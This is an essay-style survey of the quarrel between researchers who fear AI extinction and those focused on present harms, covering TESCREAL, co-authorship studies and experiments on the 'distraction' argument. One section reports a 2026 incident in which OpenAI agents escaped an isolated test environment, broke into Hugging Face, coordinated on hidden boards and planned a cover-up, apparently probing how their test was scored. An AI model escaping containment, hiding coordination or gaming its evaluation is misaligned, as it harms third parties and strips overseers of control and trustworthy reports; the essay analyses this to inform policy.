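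A sum of expected deaths also ignores justice, because it is the same whoever dies, and it leaves out harms other than death. A government that relied on it could neglect people whom officials have wrongly accused, because those people are few and still alive. People who warn of extinction can reply that risking other people's lives is also unjust. Coxon accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". The Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of torture for ChatGPT face the same risk of extinction as OpenAI's shareholders, but for a far smaller share of the profits. This is a good reply to the charge that only the privileged have reason to care about extinction, but it doesn't show that a government should let a known injustice continue so that it can work on an uncertain danger.

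The argument over future people begins with the question of what makes extinction special. In 2015 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, asked Elon Musk why he was so worried about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that Musk said climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could.

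How much the difference between the two concerns matters depends on whether future people count. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the second war is slightly worse than the first. Parfit thought losing the last 1 percent was far worse than losing the first 99, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. If the future could hold 10 trillion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10 million lives, which is more good than any programme against biased software could do.

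Many people think this conclusion is a good reason not to count future people that way. The figure of 83 million expected deaths doesn't depend on future people, but most of Musk's reason for putting AI above other disasters does. If only people alive today counted, a pandemic that killed 99 percent of us would be almost as bad as extinction. A person can also give future people some weight without letting them outweigh everyone alive today, although it is hard to say how much weight.

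### "Near-term" and "long-term"

The common labels "near-term" for present harms and "long-term" for extinction no longer fit what people believe. Coxon was warning about the end of this decade. The effects of biased decisions and lost work can last for generations, because a family that loses its home or income has less to leave to its children.

Before ChatGPT existed, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, then at Oxford and Cambridge, found that even careful writers were inconsistent in what they meant by "near-term" and "long-term" issues. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues as ones that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as ones that arise, or become much worse, when AI is much more advanced. This defines near-term issues by date but long-term issues by the state of the technology, so a superintelligence built next year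 would raise long-term issues at once.

Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two words with four questions: whether a researcher studies current systems or much more advanced ones, whether the effects are immediate or far in the future, how certain those effects are, and whether the researcher cares about effects of any size or mainly extreme ones. Each answer is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Hubinger worries about advanced systems and an extreme effect that is uncertain but could come soon. Biased hiring involves current systems and a harm that researchers understand fairly well, but its effects on inequality may last a long time and could be irreversible.

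Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a case in which the old names led to a pointless argument. Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut him by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect such systems any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never said they were coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement, which no survey about dates could settle, was about how important it is to work on the danger now and whether such work can achieve anything.

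They also warned that researchers would neglect whatever fell between the two labels, such as the lasting effects of systems already in use. For example, decades of apps that collect everything may change how people think about privacy. Both of them do most of their own research in this gap. Their four questions are more useful than the two labels, but leave out who suffers and who profits, which Whittaker and Gebru care about most.

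### One takeover or many failures?

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from Gebru's, and that hers weren't "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this division is too simple, because lesser harms might also end in an existential catastrophe.

She distinguishes two ways it could happen. A decisive risk is that a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a further shock, possibly quite a modest one, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She lists disruptions that would be familiar to any critic of present harms, including manipulation, false information, criminal and military misuse, leaks of personal data, discrimination, surveillance, and damage to jobs and the environment.

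Most importantly, she argues that these harms can make one another worse. If fake recordings become so common that people stop believing real ones, a government that warns the public about an attack on the power grid may find that half the country thinks the warning is fake. If AI has also put many people out of work, the government may have less tax money for repairs and an angrier population. A healthy society could cope with any one of these problems, but it might not cope with all of them at once.

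Kasirzadeh says this view can reconcile seemingly incompatible perspectives on AI risk. It gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about fraud and surveillance. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly argues that work on present problems, including mass surveillance, manipulation and military misuse, could also reduce longer-term existential risks. Some people in the extinction-risk camp already fear a gradual loss of control. David Krueger, for example, worries that we keep handing decisions to AI, a concern that doesn't depend on a sudden takeover.

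One difficulty is the claim that society couldn't recover. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the Second World War destroyed many of its cities, and both times the survivors rebuilt. Someone who predicts that AI's lesser harms will add up to permanent collapse has to explain why this time would be different. Such a collapse has never happened, so predicting one is open to the same complaint as predicting an AI takeover.

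The other difficulty is moral, because a present harm can matter even if it doesn't threaten society. Derek Mobley says that hiring software rejected him because of his age and race. If he is right, he has a claim against somebody whether or not society is in danger of collapse, and most critics of present harms would resent having to prove that it was. The two camps may also want different remedies even if they accept the accumulative view. Someone who expects society to fail from many small causes will want to repair each of them and may see little point in banning superintelligence, while someone who expects a takeover will still want the ban, however well the repairs go. Kasirzadeh has described an additional danger that both camps have reason to take seriously, but their two concerns remain distinct.

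### Dangers in between

Several other dangers, including cyberattacks, fit neither category because they are larger than biased hiring but more ordinary than superintelligence. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil dismisses extinction scenarios, but she thinks organised criminals could use large numbers of AI agents to break into regional banks, imitate customers' voices and empty their accounts. In an essay quoted in translation by the Japanese technology columnist yomoyomo (2026), she predicts that banks will have to disconnect from the internet within two years. Criminals already clone voices and agents have already broken into companies, so she is mostly predicting that such attacks will happen on a larger scale, though her date may well be too early.

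Biological misuse is closer to the concern about extinction, because a new disease could kill millions of people. The AI system wouldn't need goals of its own, since the person using it would supply them. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. It instead released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people. People who warn of this risk worry that a good enough AI adviser could have told the cult what it was doing wrong. Eric Xing's objection that advice can't replace skill in the laboratory applies here too. The remedies also come from both sides, since governments could restrict what models will explain and make companies check who is ordering dangerous genetic material.

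Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* adds that the race to build military AI, which is already under way, increases the risk of a catastrophic war. Such a war could begin even if people kept control of every machine.

Both camps worry about concentrated power. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises a CNN interview in which Gebru listed the concentration of power in a few companies among the problems overshadowed by talk of future machines. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an interview with Hedges, the historian Jill Lepore is more worried about the people who control AI than about AI itself. Concentrated power could also lead to an existential catastrophe. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If obedient AI could do all their work, a small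 group might keep power forever. By Bostrom's definition, that could count as an existential catastrophe even though the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

Some people hold both concerns. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon, because he thought it lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He also puts his P(doom) at 25 percent, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

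### Two readings of the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills, and had got onto the internet from an environment that OpenAI meant to keep isolated. OpenAI later brought in outside researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Futrelle, the researchers found in their 91-page report that some 1,200 agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages on their hidden boards, where they planned the attack and the attempts to cover it up.

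Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is an impression, since nobody knows what 100% would look like. A takeover would also require the agents to stay hidden and keep what they had gained, but these agents left a long written record and people stopped them. Cotra's more worrying point is that people may never get such a clear warning again, because a later swarm might hide its activity better or a company might keep quiet about it.

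Hedges goes further and says that the swarm developed its own goals. In its report, METR drew the less dramatic conclusion that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Extinction-risk researchers would still find this alarming, because it fits the idea of instrumental convergence.

Gebru thinks it is a mistake to discuss what the agents wanted. In remarks that yomoyomo quotes in Japanese translation, she recalls asking in her book whether a bridge can decide to collapse. When a bridge falls down, people ask who built such a weak bridge, not whether it was ethical or conscious, or why it made that choice. Builders need permits, and inspectors are supposed to check their work. She says that talking as though the bridge made the decision misses the point.

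Her comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats the agents' behaviour as an excuse for OpenAI, but it describes what happened less well, because a bridge doesn't try to get round its inspectors. A wild animal may be a closer comparison. In English and American law, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable if it escapes and hurts someone, however careful the keeper was and whatever the tiger was trying to do. Similarly, OpenAI could be responsible for the damage even if it lost control of its agents.

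The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's columnist takes a similar position. When he developed software, a program in a test environment could reach another system only if somebody gave it access. To break that rule, OpenAI's agents only had to be good enough at finding ways round restrictions that their developers expected to hold. They could do that without becoming conscious or deciding to take over the world.

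The two readings lead to different policies. If the cause was carelessness, permits, inspections and lawsuits should prevent most repeats. yomoyomo mentions reports that OpenAI employees had repeatedly warned executives about inadequate security, and that the company took 84 days to give notice after its agents had also got into an Australian government health insurance site. Those details support Gebru's reading. But Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own agents, so either several leading companies were careless in the same way or these systems are unusually hard to contain. Letting independent inspectors approve the test environments would provide better evidence. If agents still kept getting out, it would be much harder to blame only the builders' carelessness, and the case against building more capable agents would be stronger.

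## Why did the two groups of critics fall out, and how separate are they?

Timnit Gebru and Ajeya Cotra, who read the Hugging Face attack so differently, belong to research traditions that developed separately. Cotra's began with machines that did not yet exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI in 2000, and Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both asked what an AI far more intelligent than people would do and whether people could control it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the practical version of this work to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues. Its running example was a cleaning robot that, if rewarded for seeing no mess, may learn to disable its own vision.

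Gebru's tradition began with products already on sale. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini published "Gender Shades", a test of software from three companies that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The software was wrong about at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Research like this drew on statistics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that the two communities have different norms and in many cases had never dealt with each other in depth.

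The two groups also had different funders. Much of the money for work on extinction risk came from donors who had made fortunes in technology. Schneier on Security mentions Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who co-founded several of the best-known centres for AI safety. One of these, the Future of Life Institute, received about $4.2 million from Elon Musk's foundation in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. That year Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from several charitable foundations, including MacArthur and Ford. Critics of present harms often complain that the other side has more money and better access to government, though some in the extinction-risk camp dispute this. Technology companies have employed researchers from both groups.

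The linguist Emily Bender therefore rejects the idea of a falling-out. Her blog post *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, which Bjarnason (2023) links to under the same title and OODA Loop quotes the opening of, argues that a schism splits something that was once whole, and that no such whole ever existed. She is right about the origins. But she also describes one side as frightened by "fantasies" and the other as addressing actual harms, so she is denying that the two positions deserve equal standing. The two groups did quarrel in 2023, even though they had never been partners.

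### From Google to the pause letter

The resentment on the present-harm side goes back at least to December 2020. At the time, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI research team. They had written a paper with Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which argued that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy and absorbed prejudices from more text than anyone could check. It also warned that readers would mistake the models' fluent output for the work of someone who understood it.

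Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for agreeing, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She says it fired her. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of breaking its security rules. The press report *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* describes all four authors as pushed out of Google over the paper, but Bender and McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington.

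Many critics of present harms concluded that a company would pay for ethics research only until the research criticised its products. Newspapers around the world reported Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023. Bristow and colleagues list Hinton's dismissal of Gebru's concerns among the grievances. People had suffered professionally for raising present harms, often at companies that now at least claimed to take the danger of extinction seriously.

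The open quarrel began a few weeks before Hinton left. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter also urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree to pause quickly, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). More than 30,000 people eventually signed, although some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as part of its supporting research.

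The paper's four authors replied three days later in a statement on the website of Gebru's institute. DAIR (2023) accepts some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but says that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow them. It calls longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously in deciding what to do now) a dangerous ideology. It also says the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which it lists as worker exploitation, taking data to build products, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. It calls for laws that make companies document their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do, and for the people most affected to have a say.

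Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's central term was unclear because nobody had said what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

On policy, the two texts are closer than their tone suggests. The letter also asked for independent audits, new regulators and liability when AI causes harm, so it was unfair to say that it addressed none of the present dangers. Both texts say that technology executives should not make these decisions alone. The letter did not, however, mention workers who label disturbing text or artists whose pictures companies had used without asking.

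The two groups mainly disagreed about what GPT-4 was. In the letter, one group asked whether people should build minds that might outnumber and replace them. In the reply, the other argued that talk of digital minds exaggerates what the software can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. Gebru made much the same point after the Hugging Face attack, using bridges as an example. To sign a joint statement, one group would have had to give up its account of where the danger came from.

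The letter didn't represent everyone in the extinction-risk camp either. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published on the day of the reply, noted that the heads of the biggest companies selling AI hadn't signed. Two months later, some of them signed the Statement on AI Risk, along with more than 350 researchers, executives and others, according to Goudarzi (2023).

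The company heads' signatures made some critics more suspicious. The philosopher Seth Lazar, the programmer Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded in a joint essay that the greatest dangers of technology have come from the people who control it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had tried to answer this sort of objection in advance. On the day he published the statement, he named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent risks too, and said that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. Critics could agree with him and still ask why the statement itself mentioned only extinction.

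### TESCREAL

Gebru was also investigating where the extinction-risk camp's ideas came from. TIME describes this as one of two lines of research at DAIR, alongside its work on the badly paid people who label data and filter content for AI companies. In 2023 she and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to improve human bodies and minds with technology
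- extropianism and cosmism, which both look forward to a posthuman future in space
- singularitarianism, which expects superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- rationalism, the community that Yudkowsky founded to teach better reasoning
- effective altruism and longtermism

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build AGI are rooted in the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America, which aimed to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They think the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics also survived, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid being held to account. They propose that developers stop trying to build a system that can do everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, which people know how to test.

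These movements are linked, and most of the seven labels would fit Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by selecting embryos, and in January 2023 he apologised for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent. An ethicist who had spent years studying racist software might reasonably ask what Bostrom meant by the good of humanity.

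Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is the fullest rebuttal. Brennan is sympathetic to effective altruism but grants that the term describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks that people will die if it is delayed, yet both assume that AI will largely decide the future and that minds descended from ours should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything but agree that voters should choose the government. Brennan objects to treating anybody who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Plenty of effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

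Brennan also thinks the two sides mainly disagree about facts. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within thirty years, not on what they think about future generations. Longtermism might even make a person care more about the climate. The philosopher Toby Ord, a prominent longtermist, put the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, a risk that Brennan thinks would justify considering a temporary ban on air travel if AI and other threats didn't look worse. Torres supports a moratorium on research into advanced AI, perhaps a permanent one. That position is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Andreessen's, although the acronym covers both men.

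Brennan has the stronger argument about extinction. A person can fear it without accepting any of the seven movements, and criticizing the idea for its ancestry has the same weakness as Shyam Sankar's talk of a "doomsday cult". The history is more relevant to whether to trust the people building AGI. If a company's founders think a posthuman future would be worth enormous risks, everyone else has an interest in knowing that, even if the company's engineers are right about the dangers.

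Bristow and colleagues also think that disagreement about facts is one of the main causes of the quarrel. One side expects that somebody will eventually build AI that nobody can control, and the other considers this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Much of the bitterness follows from this disagreement, because people who raise money to prevent uncontrollable AI look deluded or dishonest to those who think it a fantasy, and people who mock the idea look reckless to those who think it likely. Critics of present harms have called the fear of uncontrollable AI a fetish and compared it to a religion, while people on the other side have likened work on biased software to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

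The two groups also differ in their values. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety side as mostly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, and the ethics side as mostly concerned with those who are already worst off. Two people with different values could agree that the chance of extinction was 1 percent and still divide a research budget very differently.

### Who writes papers with whom

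Open letters and insults come from a small number of well-known people, so they may be a poor guide to how most researchers behave. Two teams have instead studied research papers, comparing the fields of AI safety and AI ethics, which are broader than the two camps.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classed papers with only safety terms as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using the terms in all of that author's papers. Then they linked every pair of co-authors among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers.

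They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined people in the same field. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50 percent. The figures for each field are oddly lower than the total, at 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. This is because a link between the fields lowers both fields' figures but appears only once in the total. Suppose there are 100 such links. For 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links to stay in safety, there must be 277 links inside safety, since 277 is 73.5 percent of 377. By the same reasoning there must be about 214 inside ethics. The share of all links that stay inside a field is then

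(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 491 / 591 ≈ 0.831

or 83.1 percent, exactly as Roytburg and Miller report. The same calculation also reproduces their totals after they removed the 100 or 200 best-connected authors, so the match is no accident.

The calculation assumes that everyone belongs to one of two groups, but by Roytburg and Miller's labels, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 percent, are mixed. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted these people, and they describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That can't be right, because by their definitions a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can't have written a paper together. If only pure authors were counted, every link would be within a field and the figure would be 100 percent.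 Roytburg and Miller must have put at least some mixed authors into one field or the other, presumably the one each person wrote about more.

An author who has published on both subjects may therefore count as an insider in one of them, and the headline figure doesn't show how many people do work on both. The "mixed" label is also loose, because the safety terms include "testing" and "validation". A study of biased hiring software could be labelled mixed because its authors had validated their method, so the fact that half of the authors are mixed is weak evidence of cooperation. The 83.1 percent figure is also weak evidence of a feud, since researchers generally write with people who study the same thing and the paper doesn't compare these results with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

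Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that very few people connect the fields. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 percent of the connections to 5 percent of papers, but their results count authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appear on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the best-connected 5 percent still appeared on 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with safety and ethics. A few scientists have a great many co-authors, so most chains between any two groups will pass through them.

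The fields look less separate when longer chains of co-authors are counted. Within three steps (a co-author's co-author's co-author), 4.1 percent of pairs of safety researchers are connected, compared with 2.3 percent of pairs of ethics researchers and 1.8 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field. Within five steps, the figures are 23.6, 15.0 and 16.9 percent. Two ethics researchers are then slightly less likely to be connected than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, so the ethics field is itself rather scattered.

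### Silence in print

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used 3,555 papers to study what the two groups write about each other, which co-authorship doesn't show. For ethics, they took everything the field's two main conferences had published since both began in 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they extended an earlier collection with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

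They then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions, whether to attack or support them, and one for how far it combined the concerns of both fields. They treated a score of 3 or 4 as high, which gives four possible combinations. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text wasn't available.

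| | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Coexistence | No | Yes | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Bridging | Yes | Yes | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Confrontation | Yes | No | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Of the papers, 95.4 percent score low on both counts. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to it. Confrontation is rare on both sides, but ethics papers are more than four times as likely to be confrontational (26 against 6). One such paper argues that fears of losing control assume AI products work, when many don't. The difference may partly reflect the fields' habits, because criticising other people's assumptions is normal in the social sciences and less common in engineering.

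Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on teaching a robot to explore a room without breaking anything has no particular reason to discuss biased hiring, and it would get the lowest scores even if its author cared about hiring bias. Most of the 95.4 percent probably reflects ordinary specialisation.

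The scores also depend on a model's judgment. To check it, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare categories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are weaker evidence that the model scored the papers correctly, because its explanations had influenced the second round of human scores.

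The remaining 100 papers in the check were a random sample of those the model had called disengaged. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could be wrong about as many as 3 percent of the rest, so about 100 more papers might engage with or draw on the other field. That would increase the three small categories by more than half but barely change the main result, since over 92 percent of papers would still be disengaged. The figure of 6 confrontational safety papers is much less reliable, because reclassifying a few papers would double or halve it.

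Neither study can show what researchers think of one another. Someone who never mentions the other field in print may despise it or be friends with people who work in it, and reviewers tend to remove insults before publication. Both studies also leave out the pause letter and the reply to it, which aren't research papers, and Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument, which appeared in the journal *First Monday* and not at any of the conferences studied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they miss social media and forums such as LessWrong, and that the hostility may come mainly from funding and lobbying, which they didn't study.

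The figures suggest that the two groups mostly ignore each other, and that the public quarrel is among a fairly small number of prominent people. Most researchers in both fields have apparently never written anything against the other side, though a journalist who interviewed only the prominent people would think the two fields were hostile to each other.

### Attempts to join the fields

Papers that engage with the other field often do so over human values. About three in ten of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged ones. Safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those are. Some papers use these methods to answer that question. Others object that people's values conflict too much to combine into a single target.

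The two groups also have practical reasons to work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that some ways of stopping a language model from producing toxic text also bias it against marginalised groups. A safety team that tested only for toxic output would consider the problem solved, while an ethics team that measured only bias might recommend removing the safeguard. Each team would need the other's tests to see the harm caused by its own solution.

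Roytburg and Miller propose tests that require a model to do well on both counts, for example by resisting attempts to get round its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. They also want conferences to require that some papers have both technical and social scientists as authors. That would increase the number of links between the fields, though people can co-author a paper without learning much from each other.

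The main organisation trying to bring the researchers together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell helped to found and which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its name and purpose cover both fields, but Roytburg and Miller note that its calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call this coexistence, since the two groups can attend the same conference without going to any of the same talks.

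The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, went further. Its contributors in January 2025 included Hinton and Russell as well as Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Deborah Raji, who has long studied failures of AI products in use. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report largely neglects bias and fairness. That is too harsh, because the report has sections on bias, jobs, privacy and the environment as well as loss of control. It shows that people from both traditions can agree on a description of the evidence when they aren't asked to rank the dangers.

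Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that forcing the two fields together could dilute both, and that some of the disagreements are about values and may never go away. Bristow and colleagues worry more that the two sides will become opposing parties, because people then stop listening to anyone who agrees with the other side about anything. They hope people with mixed views can explain each group to the other.

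Some subjects have attracted very few people from either side. Among the 163 papers that engaged with or drew on the other field, only six dealt with the danger that many AI systems, each safe alone, might collude or fail together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, a year before hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face together.

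## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention, money or lawmaking away from present harms. If this is right, people who warn of extinction make life worse for rejected job applicants and wrongly accused families, even when their warnings are sincere.

The argument is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, a humanities scholar said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. Lennard made the argument more sharply in September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. She wrote that, whether or not the executives who warned of extinction believed what they said, such talk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already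 known harms". She was also suspicious of the timing, because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They begin with a Buddhist tale about a hare that feels a fruit fall on its head, decides the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They argue that people give extinction more weight than the evidence supports because it is so dramatic. They also point out that many of those who warn of it run technology companies, which have a financial interest in how the public thinks about AI. Others are longtermists, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, concedes that longtermism favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty.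 Jecker and colleagues still want people to consider extinction, but alongside other dangers.

They give good reasons why attention might shift, but neither they nor Lennard measure whether it has. The argument combines four claims, and each needs different evidence:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. Experiments can test this.
- News organisations cover extinction in place of present harms. This requires counting stories before and after a wave of warnings.
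- Donors and governments spend money on extinction that they would otherwise have spent on present harms. This requires budgets, and some idea of where else the money would have gone.
- Legislators pass laws about catastrophe in place of laws about present harms. The record of bills can help to test this.

### What five headlines do to a reader

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern on 10,800 people. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only those the results supported.

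Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ between groups only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

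The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
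| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 were false, about three or four would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

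The headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of present harms also rose, whereas distraction would have lowered them, although only the February rise is statistically convincing. In June, whichever headlines they had read, people also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level and didn't recur in June. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so the experiments don't rule out a small loss of concern, and the paper's title is a little too strong. Hoes put the finding better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically"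 come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Oddly, people also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of present ones. Anyone really imagining the end of humanity would presumably rate it higher. Perhaps they weren't imagining it, or perhaps they had already scored present harms so high that the scale had little room left.

Years of warnings might affect people more than the couple of minutes it takes to read five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 percent among 89 people surveyed before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. These people had chosen to attend, but the result suggests that longer exposure to the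 warnings can have a stronger effect than five headlines. The survey covered only existential risk, so it can't show whether attendees became less worried about anything else.

Hoes and Gilardi's three ratings also don't measure priorities. Someone can still think that biased software does great harm but decide that the government should deal with extinction first, which is what the distraction argument predicts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions, whose funding and regulatory attention the experiments didn't study.

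When the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, who had signed one of the sceptical responses to the extinction statement in 2023, said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the evidence was against it both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that lobby governments, because AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work without wanting to cooperate.

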